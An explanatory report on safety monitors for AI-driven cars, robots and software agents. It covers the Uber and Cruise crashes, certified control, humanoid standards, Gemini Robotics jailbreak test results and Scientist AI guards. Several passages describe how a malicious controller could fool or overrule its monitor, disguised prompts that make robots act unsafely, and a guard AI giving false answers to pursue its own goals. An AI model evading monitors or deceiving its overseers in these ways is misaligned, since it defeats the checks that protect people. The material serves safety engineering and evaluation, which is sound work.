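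The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Reaching full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds, which was longer than the time left before impact. By a rough calculation, braking within these limits from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, while applying the full 7 m/s² at once would have reduced it to below 20 mph.

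Uber relied on the operator as its backup controller. She had spent 34% of the drive looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The board named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which sets in when people supervise a machine but rarely have to intervene. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Uber told the board that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

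### Two systems and one set of brakes

Volvo's system had its own way of detecting pedestrians, so Uber's classification errors would not have affected it. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop to miss her.

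These results are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. The real car was also travelling at between 43 and 44 mph at that moment, while Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system could misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. For example, if Uber's software tried to swerve round an object while Volvo's system commanded full braking, the hard braking would leave the tyres less grip for steering, and the combination could fail where either manoeuvre alone would have worked.

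The brake module could apply the harder of the two systems' braking commands, but then a false alarm from either system would stop the car. If Uber's commands always took priority, Volvo's system could not act when Uber's software was wrong, which is when the car would need it. Uber chose to switch Volvo's system off. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of safety, because Uber had not replaced all of the system's functions. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own software drove, so the two systems evidently could be made to work together.

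### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) commissioned an investigation report, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed it with California's utilities regulator. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the report's timelines into one.

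The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's own path. The woman landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that a brake command at that instant would have barely avoided contact, but the software sent one about half a second later. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. Koopman replies that the software had earlier warnings, since it had tracked a pedestrian who stopped in traffic and was hit a few feet away. Both can be right, because matching the reactions of a surprised human is a low standard for a car with sensors on every side.

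The dragging followed from a series of steps after the impact:

1. The car registered a collision. To determine where it had been hit, the software consulted the last tracked positions of nearby objects.
2. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar. Only her raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.
3. For a frontal impact, Cruise's rules would have required an emergency stop. For this side impact, they required the car to pull over into the outermost lane.
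4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not accept its position as a stopping place.
5. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again a twentieth of a second later.

With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though it had recorded the wrong kind of collision. Instead, it moved and reached 7.7 mph. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

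The car stopped because of a check unrelated to detecting pedestrians. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction 5.8 seconds after the impact and stopped the car three seconds later. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check was crude, but it measured the wheels directly, so errors in the lidar tracking could not affect it.

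### A fallback for the wrong situation

Cruise's car was trying to reach a stopped state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the definition is weaker than the name suggests, since it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over is sensible for a car with a failed sensor on a busy road, where other vehicles might hit it, but it is one of the worst things a car can do with someone trapped underneath.

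The safe set of Cruise's fallback did not include a car with a person underneath it, and the car lacked the ability to recognise that situation. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so testing each component against its specification might not have revealed a problem.

Al-Eryani's cautious monitor for phone networks suggests a better rule, which is to consider every situation that fits the measurements and choose an action that is acceptable in all of them. After an impact with a small, poorly tracked object, one of those situations is a person under the wheels, so standing still would have been the better choice. A stationary car does block traffic, and San Francisco officials had already objected to Cruise cars that stopped and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from Cruise's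 remote assistance staff before moving. They connected to it within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Cruise had no built-in pause at this point, although one would have done little harm, unlike Uber's, which came when a second was too long to wait.

Outsiders can assess a safety layer's failures only if the company describes them fully, and the accident also affected how far regulators could trust Cruise's evidence. Cruise's managers knew about the dragging by the next morning. In their first meetings with regulators, they relied on a video to show it rather than describing it themselves. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The Cruise report found poor judgment but no proof of intent to mislead.

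### When the driving software can overrule the safety layer

A safety layer can also lose its value at the design stage. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes designs in which a safety monitor, the "Checker", is supposed to prevent the primary controller, the "Doer", from causing harm. The designers apply strict safety standards only to the Checker, but then give the Doer a way to overrule it.

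Designers sometimes make the safety layer depend on the driving software by accident. The safety layer may take over only when the driving software stops working, which it detects from the software's self-tests and a "heartbeat", a regular signal that the software is running. But a timer in the computer might keep sending the heartbeat after most of the driving software has crashed or started producing wrong results. The safety layer then leaves the software in control while it steers the car into danger.

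Designers may also deliberately let the driving software override the safety layer, to make the car more useful. A simple safety layer keeps a wide margin around obstacles, so it might stop a car from entering an alley only slightly wider than the car. The driving software has a more detailed picture of the surroundings and could steer the car through. Letting it override the safety layer by signaling that the path is safe works in the alley, but malfunctioning driving software could send the same signal in front of a wall.

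The driving software then becomes safety-critical again because the car's safety depends on that message being true, so it loses the exemption that IEC 61508 allows when a separate monitor meets the strict requirements instead. Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that designers must either accept a cautious car or make the safety layer more sophisticated and verify the added parts.

They suggest testing for such dependencies by assuming that the driving software is malicious, knows the whole design and tries to cause the worst possible harm. If it could succeed, the software is safety-relevant. Uber's car fails this test because engaging the driving software switched off the independent braking system. A car whose monitor prevents only collisions straight ahead also fails, since malicious software could park it on a railway crossing. Synergistic Simplex, the design that lets a safety layer ignore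 obstacles outside the car's lane, depends on a neural network to find the lane. A malicious network could make the safety layer ignore an obstacle by misreporting where the lane is.

The test is stricter than ordinary failures require, because real driving software isn't malicious. Koopman, Kane and Black let designers argue that a dangerous combination is unlikely, but only with strong evidence. That evidence seems hard to get for software that changes with every round of training.

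### Why a simple monitor sees too little

Making the safety layer more sophisticated brings back the problem it was meant to solve. In *Certified Control* (2021), Jackson, Richmond and colleagues from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute say that a monitor should be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), tolerant (it doesn't intervene unnecessarily) and sensitive (it prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor for a car can't be all three.

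| Monitor | Verifiable | Tolerant | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lets the car move | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary emergency braking by radar | Yes, if simple enough | Mostly | No, it may brake too late |
| Uses the car's full perception software | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |

Aircraft avoid much of this difficulty. The Boeing 777 has a complex controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. This works because an aircraft's instruments supply fairly simple measurements, and the control software is the complicated part. In a car, the harder job is interpreting images and laser reflections to work out what is on the road.

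A lidar's beams, for example, reflect off falling snow as well as cars. Suppose a simple monitor brakes whenever at least 10% of the beams ahead hit something too close. It would miss a motorcycle that blocked fewer than 10% of them. Lowering the threshold would catch the motorcycle but make the car brake for snow on an empty road. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles could avoid both errors, but it would probably be too complicated to verify.

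### A driver that has to supply evidence

In certified control, the primary controller does the difficult part of the job. Before each action, it must send the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if necessary, an explanation of what the readings show. The monitor checks only whether the selected readings prove that the action is safe, so it doesn't have to interpret the whole scene.

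Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, and the design depends on this difference. Solving a maze may take a long time, but anyone can quickly check a line drawn through it. The controller can use any neural network to find the evidence, while the monitor needs only a short, fixed procedure to check it.

To drive straight on in snow, the controller picks out lidar beams that passed between the flakes and reflected off something further away. Each is physical evidence that nothing blocked that line. An earlier version of the paper, Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, describes what the monitor then checks:

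- The readings must come from the sensor. The lidar signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot invent them.
- The points must lie beyond the car's stopping distance.
- They must cover the whole width of a lane and the height of a typical vehicle.
- They must be close enough together that no obstacle above a certain size could fit between them.

If a child is standing in the lane, no beam can pass through her, so the controller can't provide complete evidence that the lane is clear. The monitor rejects the certificate regardless of whether the controller has classified her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle. It can then block the action or replace it with a safer one. In Tempe, a monitor like this would have had grounds to brake once Herzberg was in the lane and within stopping distance. By a rough calculation, that was about when Volvo's system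 braked in simulation.

This also removes the need for an override. In the narrow alley, the controller can submit readings that show the gap is wide enough, and the monitor can check them. The design is meant to prevent even a malicious controller from getting approval for an unsafe action, as Koopman, Kane and Black's test requires.

### What the certified control tests covered

Chow and colleagues tested the lidar certificate only on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car fitted with a lidar and a camera. They used coloured tape for lane lines and confetti for snow. They also built certificates for following a lane, which they tested on the car and in simulation with openpilot, a driver-assistance program. One of these combined camera and lidar data to check that the supposed lane lines lay flat on the ground.

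Jackson and colleagues then formally verified the lidar certificate and reported that far less code needed verification. The lane certificates had no such proof. The work supports the claim that a small checker can be verified and can run on a moving vehicle. The laboratory tests with confetti can't show how often a full-sized car would brake needlessly in a blizzard, or how often it would miss something.

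The monitor still depends on the sensors, the brakes and the steering working correctly. It would count a lidar beam that passes through a glass door as evidence of an open road. The test car's lidar had only 16 rows of beams. If neighbouring rows were 2 degrees apart, the gap between them would be 0.7 metres at a distance of 20 metres, enough for a low obstacle to fit through. The monitor would also have to check how old each reading is, or a faulty controller could keep submitting genuine readings of a road that was empty a minute ago.

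A harder limitation is that the lidar certificate describes only the present. The lane ahead of the Cruise car was clear until the woman landed in it, so the car could have produced valid certificates almost until then. Anticipating her fall would have required a prediction about the adjacent lane, which a signed sensor reading cannot provide.

### Separate checks on learned drivers at Waymo and Nvidia

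Neural networks have since taken over more of the driving. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo described a large model that interprets sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A separate validation layer in the car checks the trajectory. According to Waymo, the model also produces signals for this check. If the validation layer depends on those signals, an object missing from the model's output could also be missing from the check.

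In January 2026, Nvidia described a different arrangement for the driver-assistance software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A learned system does the main driving, and a conventional safety system runs in parallel to provide redundancy and limits. The two systems probably share the car's cameras and radars, so a blinded camera could affect both. The human driver must still supervise, which adds a third safeguard, but drivers can stop paying attention, as Uber's operator did.

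Both companies' accounts describe how the parts fit together, but not how often the checker rejects a trajectory, how many dangerous trajectories it misses or how often it intervenes unnecessarily. Waymo also publishes crash rates for its fleet. These are better evidence of its cars' safety than a description of the architecture, but they measure the learned driver and the checker together, so they cannot show how much the checker contributes.

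Fleets also take a long time to build up a record on the rarest accidents. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers. They add that any change to the code invalidates the record, so a company would have to start counting again whenever it retrained its driving software.

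## Humanoid and mobile robots run by AI models

A car's safety layer has to interpret a whole street, but the one around a conventional factory robot only has to detect when something comes too close and stop the machine. Factories have done this for decades with equipment that contains no AI, and the equipment works the same way whether a fixed program or a neural network moves the robot.

### The scanner and the stop circuit

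A typical installation has a laser scanner, a safety controller and a stop circuit. The scanner sweeps a beam horizontally at about shin height and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. While the zone around the robot is empty, the scanner sends two signals to the safety controller, a small computer with a short, fixed program. When something enters the zone, both signals stop and the controller halts the robot. A cut cable also stops the robot, because the motors run only while both signals arrive. The motion software cannot override the circuit.

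ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, calls this a protective stop. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button. Engineers can choose among three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, and mechanical brakes hold the arm. Category 1 uses the motors to bring the robot to rest and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings the robot to rest but leaves the power on, while the safety controller checks that the robot stays still.

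The scanner, controller and circuit must meet a strict integrity level, but the motion software does not have to. A common requirement for robots is "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

### A worked separation distance

A robot that stops whenever someone enters a large zone loses a lot of working time. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also covers speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot may slow down as a person approaches and has to stop only if they come closer than a calculated distance:

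S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed, which engineers usually take to be 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the safety system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the robot's braking distance. C allows for an arm that reaches over the scanner's beam before the scanner detects a leg, and Z covers errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

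Suppose the safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes at 3.75 m/s². With 0.85 metres for C and 0.10 for Z, the distances in metres are:

| Allowance | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Robot moves while the system reacts | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Robot brakes | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Reach over the beam | 0.85 | 0.85 |
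| Measurement errors | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.20 | 1.28 |

By slowing down, the robot can keep working with a person almost a metre closer. At the higher speed, the person's walking makes up more than a third of the total separation distance. The robot and the person both keep moving while the robot reacts, so every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.31 metres.

An arm bolted to the floor can meet these requirements without a fence. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that SGS Fimko, an outside certification company, had certified its MR-1 arm to ISO 10218-1, with every safety function at performance level d. The arm has built-in sensors that detect approaching objects, and it can move at 10 m/s. At that speed it covers its 0.9-metre reach in less than a tenth of a second, so it has to slow down well before anyone comes within range. Mantis claims the arm is the first of its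 kind.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Wheeled warehouse robots use onboard scanners to stop when a person gets too close. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonie Wise points out that these robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas humanoids are useful because they touch things. She adds that a humanoid also has to balance, which is a second difficulty.

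Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safe. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so a category 0 stop, which cuts their power immediately, can make it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The article comes from Fort Robotics, which sells safety controllers and would benefit if humanoid makers decided they needed better ones, but that doesn't change the fact that a two-legged robot can fall when it loses power.

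Some humanoids weigh close to 200 pounds, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report from a robotics conference in Chicago. By a rough calculation, if a rigid body 1.7 metres tall topples from standing, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, the speed it would reach in a 2.5-metre drop. The separation formula doesn't account for falls. At the slower speed in the table, a person may be 1.28 metres away when the robot stops, and a 1.7-metre robot that lost its balance there could land on them. A humanoid can also fall while standing still, so slowing it down doesn't solve the problem.

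A humanoid needs a backup controller that keeps it balanced while it stops, and perhaps lowers it into a crouch. This backup would need power, working joints, orientation sensors and balancing software, all of which would become part of the safety function. The scanner and stop circuit relied on only one part of the arm, its brakes. On some humanoids, the balancing software is a trained neural network, which engineers can't verify the way they verify a stop circuit.

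Even a perfect backup can't help if a leg has failed. Neura Robotics told the Journal that its 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. A robot that collapses this way hits a smaller area than one that topples, but it would still injure a hand or foot underneath it. Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting its robot's arms on a wheeled base with the heavy battery at the bottom, and its co-founder says that the robot "will not fall". A wheeled base seems the better choice for a warehouse with flat floors, but it can't handle stairs and rough ground, which are a large part of the reason to use legs.

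### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

No safety standard yet covers humanoids in factories. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for one, which describes how existing standards fall short. ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in industry.

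ISO says the new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. The committee grouped robots by whether they fall when the power fails, regardless of how many arms and legs they have. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Franklin describes falling after a loss of power as a new hazard that the standard must take into account.

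By June 2026, the committee was reviewing a draft of the standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part in the project. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* lists the remaining steps as wider comment and voting, then final approval. Novanta supplies robot parts and belongs to the working group. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, three years after the project was approved, and calls this fast for a standard.

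ISO has published the draft's scope but not its requirements, so outsiders can't yet tell what a robot will have to do when it loses power. Writing such a requirement is hard without an agreed test. According to The Robot Report, the engineering association IEEE convened a study group of more than 60 people, led by Aaron Prather of ASTM. The group called for measures of stability and for tests of how robots behave when they fall. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather calls the ISO group's work on testing dynamic stability crucial.

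The standard will also apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover homes, where several companies plan to sell humanoids. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months. On Franklin's timetable, the standard would appear at about the same time or later. Koetsier quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about ten years behind automated cars in collecting data on rare situations, such as a half-hidden pet in a cluttered room. iMerit supplies data for training AI, so Cass has a commercial reason to stress the shortage of such data.

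### What Nvidia's Halos puts on separate hardware

In June 2026, Nvidia launched Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware and software that adapts its car safety technology to robots. The first user is Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit handles goods in factories and warehouses. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI safety software would run on, writes that traditional safety methods "can not work anymore" once robots work outside cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key".

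IGX Thor, the computer at the centre of Halos, includes a "safety island", a small processor that is physically isolated from the main processors and has its own power, clocks and connections. Circuits throughout the chip check for hardware errors, and Halos passes these errors to the safety island and to a separate microcontroller. In one of the two software versions, a hypervisor also divides the computer into two virtual machines. One runs AI and ordinary applications under Linux, and the other runs safety-critical functions under QNX, an operating system long used in certified products. Nesti and colleagues isolated the neural network on their rover in much the same way.

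This should protect well against a faulty chip or a crashed AI program. But if a worker crouches behind a pallet and the neural network classifies her as part of the load, no circuit has failed and the safety island receives no error. Nvidia counts more than 22,000 safety mechanisms in the chip, but that number doesn't measure how often the network misses people.

Agility is building IGX Thor and the Halos software into its own system for detecting people. Nvidia describes the safety island as "SIL 3 capable" under IEC 61508. SIL 3, an integrity level, allows less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. "Capable" means that a builder may use the component in a SIL 3 function, but the complete function, including the cameras and the detection software, still has to qualify.

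Nvidia also cites assessments by two German inspection companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, as confirming that its technology for both cars and robots complies with safety standards. These independent assessments cover Nvidia's platform, and a robot maker can't transfer them to a detection system that it builds on top. Agility has joined Nvidia's Halos inspection laboratory, which prepares members for certification by outside bodies (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*). Independent evidence about Digit would therefore come from an outside certificate, and the laboratory's approval would be a step towards it. When Nvidia launched Halos, the Digits at one car-parts factory were still working inside a Plexiglas cage.

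### Cameras on the wall

Halos also offers software that monitors a workplace through fixed cameras and can change a robot's behaviour. A wall camera can cover the space behind a rack, or the floor hidden from a humanoid by a large box in its arms. The Cruise robotaxi had a similar blind spot, because its own body kept it from detecting most of the woman underneath it.

The second viewpoint helps less if the same neural network interprets both sets of images, because the network might fail to recognise a worker in unusual clothing from either angle. The external system also needs time to process the images and send a command. If this takes 0.2 seconds longer than the onboard scanner, the robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs another 0.62 metres of separation when it relies on the external cameras. The robot must also respond safely when the connection drops, and a humanoid must do more than cut its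 power, because it could fall.

Amit Goel of Nvidia told the Journal that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". If the functional layer signals that Digit is about to pick up a box, the safety layer needn't treat the box as an intruder. But this communication can create the kind of command override that Koopman, Kane and Black warn against.

### Whether AI should carry the safety function

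*Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), by Michael Bearman, takes the opposite position to Nvidia's. The magazine labels the article "Contributed", so its author is not on staff, and contributors to trade magazines often work for companies with a stake in the subject.

There is a good argument for Bearman's position, whatever his interests. Engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that an AI detector meets performance level d. A fleet of 500 robots running day and night would take 250 days to accumulate those hours, and retraining the detector would restart the count, as with automated cars. The maker of a laser scanner can instead analyse the scanner's circuits and short program, and the result stays valid until the design changes.

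A scanner can't distinguish a person from a box. Digit has to touch a box to pick it up, so if the scanner stops the robot for anything within half a metre, the robot can never pick anything up. If engineers switch off that part of the zone during each pick, nothing stops the robot from crushing a hand that reaches round the box from the other side. With a detector that recognised hands, the protection could stay on. Cars that brake for falling snow have the same problem, but it is more acute for humanoids because their work requires them to touch things.

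Both sides can be right about different uses of the detector. If the AI can only slow the robot when it recognises a person, while a certified scanner enforces a minimum distance, the scanner still protects anyone the AI misses. But if the robot may move closer than the scanner would permit when the AI judges an object to be a box, a mistake removes that protection, so the AI needs the full integrity level. The first arrangement is defensible today, at least for a robot that can stop without falling, but nobody has published the evidence that the second would need for a humanoid.

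Some robots can limit their force instead of their distance from people. The specification that preceded the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 set force limits for each part of the human body, such as about 140 newtons of steady force on a hand. A gripper that can't exceed the limit doesn't need to identify what it is holding. Brad Porter's company Cobot takes a similar approach with wheeled robots that move at walking speed and have a modest grip. Limiting the force of a heavy humanoid's hands would not protect people if the robot fell on them.

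### Hazards of meaning

A robot can respect every limit on force and distance and still hurt someone. For example, it might slowly and gently hand a mug of fresh coffee to a three-year-old. The danger depends on what is in the mug and who is taking it, so the same movement would be harmless if the child's mother took the mug.

*ASIMOV Benchmark v2*, a set of safety tests by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses this example along with a box that is too heavy to lift. A simple check could catch the heavy box, because sensors in the robot's joints would register the excess load as soon as it began to lift. The coffee is harder to check for. With a thermometer in its gripper, the robot could be forbidden to carry anything above 50°C, but then it couldn't serve coffee to anyone. A more useful rule would require the robot to recognise a child, so the check would again depend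 on a neural network.

*Bridging Intelligence and Instinct* (Zhang and Lu, 2023) describes a mobile robot in which a language model makes the plans and an "instinct" layer beneath it checks every command. The layer's modules, each on its own chip, handle tasks such as avoiding obstacles and preventing overload, and can block commands that conflict with those tasks. These checks could stop the robot from driving into a wall, but not from delivering coffee to a child. The language model might catch that problem, but it receives all its sensor data through the instinct layer in simplified form. If the simplified data record only "person, 1 metre ahead", the model has no way to identify the person as a child.

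Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that software should independently check the output of large AI models "wherever correctness can be formally specified", with a verified controller ready to take over. They set out a research agenda and haven't built the whole system. A stopping distance can be formally specified, but nobody has a specification of the hazards that depend on what an object is that covers hot drinks, medicines, sharp toys and everything else a household might contain.

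*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or ethics.

### How Gemini Robotics divides the work

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models control robots of several makes. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* divides the safeguards around them into semantic, physical and operational ones, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another. Semantic safeguards address hazards that a model has to recognize from context. In one example, a model given a video of a child near an electrical outlet identifies the risk of electric shock and places the last chance to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

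The models also provide a physical safeguard by stopping work when a person enters the robot's area. Google DeepMind warned when describing version 1.5 that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and told users that they are responsible for using the models and any equipment safely. This division of responsibility is sensible if the robot's maker provides a certified stop beneath the AI layer. Without one, the AI would be the only layer protecting people from collisions.

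*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model that passes movements to a second model. The planning model can halt a humanoid when someone is nearby, then resume once the area is clear. It also uses video to identify when something happens, such as when a cup is full. In tests of this ability, its average timing error was 0.96 seconds. A person walks about a metre and a half in that time, so the same error in detecting people would use up most of the separation distance in the worked example.

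Gemini Robotics 2.5, which followed on 10 November 2026, checks its own reasoning for hazards while the robot moves. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that the share of tasks completed safely rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. Since the share can't exceed 100%, the earlier version must have completed at most 70% of tasks safely with people nearby. In some of the others, the robot may have harmlessly stopped before finishing, but the percentages don't separate harmless failures from dangerous ones.

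The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise unsafe requests to a robot. It tested its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, against the older Gemini Robotics ER 2. Published accounts of the results disagree:

| Account | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 99.5% | 82% |
| UA.News, relaying Ars Technica | 98.8% | 73.5% |

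Both accounts attribute their figures to the company, and neither explains the difference. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* says the set has 1,500 prompts. The new model therefore failed on about 8 prompts by one account and about 18 by the other.

Either result is a large improvement, but the difference between them matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 39% chance that at least one worked. At 1.2%, the chance would be 70%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than one who works through a fixed list of prompts.

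UA.News also reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands. A supervisor can take a second to check whether an instruction is harmful before the robot starts, but a protective stop has to act faster, so it must run on the robot or nearby in the workplace.

Tests of AI-run robots by outside researchers have been less encouraging. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes earlier research by Robocurve, without linking it to a particular Gemini model. In one test, the researchers put a baby doll next to a baguette and told the robot to stab the object that wasn't the bread. Limiting the robot's force would offer little protection here, since a knife can injure a baby with very little force. The robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of the trials, and in 88% when the researchers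 blurred the camera images. The blurring changed only what the robots could make out, so a dirty lens might have the same effect without any attacker.

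## Guardrails for general-purpose software agents

A robot's safety layer can keep a minimum distance or limit force even when it can't identify what is in front of the robot. A guard has much less to measure when an AI agent edits files, sends messages or changes how servers run. The command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds duplicates or the only copy of a company's accounts. The guard therefore has to predict what a command will do and decide whether the result is acceptable.

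### A predictor with no goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a guard called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing any goals. They distrust today's AI models as guards because those models learn by imitating human writing and earning rewards, and either process could give a model unintended goals. A guard with such goals might give false answers to advance them.

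Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing those theories. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. As a guard for another AI, it would work in three steps:

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
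2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, it blocks the action.

After the guard blocks an action, a simpler AI with narrower powers might take over, like a backup controller. The guard also has to refuse questions that assume an impossible condition, because training cannot single out a correct answer to them. The probability of harm given a condition is the probability of both occurring divided by the probability of the condition, which is zero divided by zero when the condition is impossible.

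### One deletion, and an error in the estimate

Suppose a company tells its agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes to delete a folder that nobody has opened for two years. The guard blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of violating the rule "never delete anything the company needs". If "needs" refers only to daily work, the guard estimates a 0.1% chance of a violation. If it also covers records that the law requires the company to keep, the estimate is 2%. The second interpretation includes the first, so the chance of violating at least one is 2%, and the guard blocks the deletion.

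A guard that averaged the interpretations, giving the first a weight of 70%, would have calculated 0.67% and allowed it. Checking every plausible interpretation is more cautious, but a guard that counts far-fetched interpretations as plausible will block almost everything.

Now suppose the company confirms that it keeps its legal records elsewhere, and the guard's estimate falls to 0.4%. What happens next depends on how accurate that estimate is. The last column shows the expected result if the agent made 10,000 proposals of this kind:

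| Guard's estimate | True probability of harm | Decision | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4% | Allow | 40 harmful deletions |
| 0.4% | 4% | Allow | 400 harmful deletions |
| 4% | 0.4% | Block | No harmful deletions, but 9,960 harmless ones blocked |

Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guard also estimate its own margin of error and become stricter when the margin is wide. If it put the probability between 0.1% and 5%, it could compare the upper figure with the threshold and block the deletion. This helps with errors that the guard can detect, such as those caused by too little computation. But if the guard has no information that the folder holds the only copy of the payroll, it may report a narrow range around the wrong number.

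Small risks can add up to a large one even when the guard estimates each accurately. An agent that takes 500 actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of harm, has an 87% chance of causing harm at least once, even if the guard correctly applied its rule to each action. Keeping the total below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.002% per action, which might block most useful actions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, accept that individually acceptable steps can combine into a larger harm. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the steps, but leave the details to future work.

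### When blocking is also risky

The 2026 paper changes the test that the guard applies. The guard now compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting:

increase in risk = L(harm if the action goes ahead) − L(harm if the guard withholds it)

L is the log-odds of a probability p, or ln(p / (1 − p)). The guard blocks an action if the increase in L reaches a set limit, and it counts any decrease as zero. If the chance of harm is 0.1% without the deletion and 0.4% with it, L increases by about 1.39. But a rise from 10% to 31% gives about the same increase, so a limit of 1.4 would allow both. Designers who use this test may therefore want a second limit on the absolute risk.

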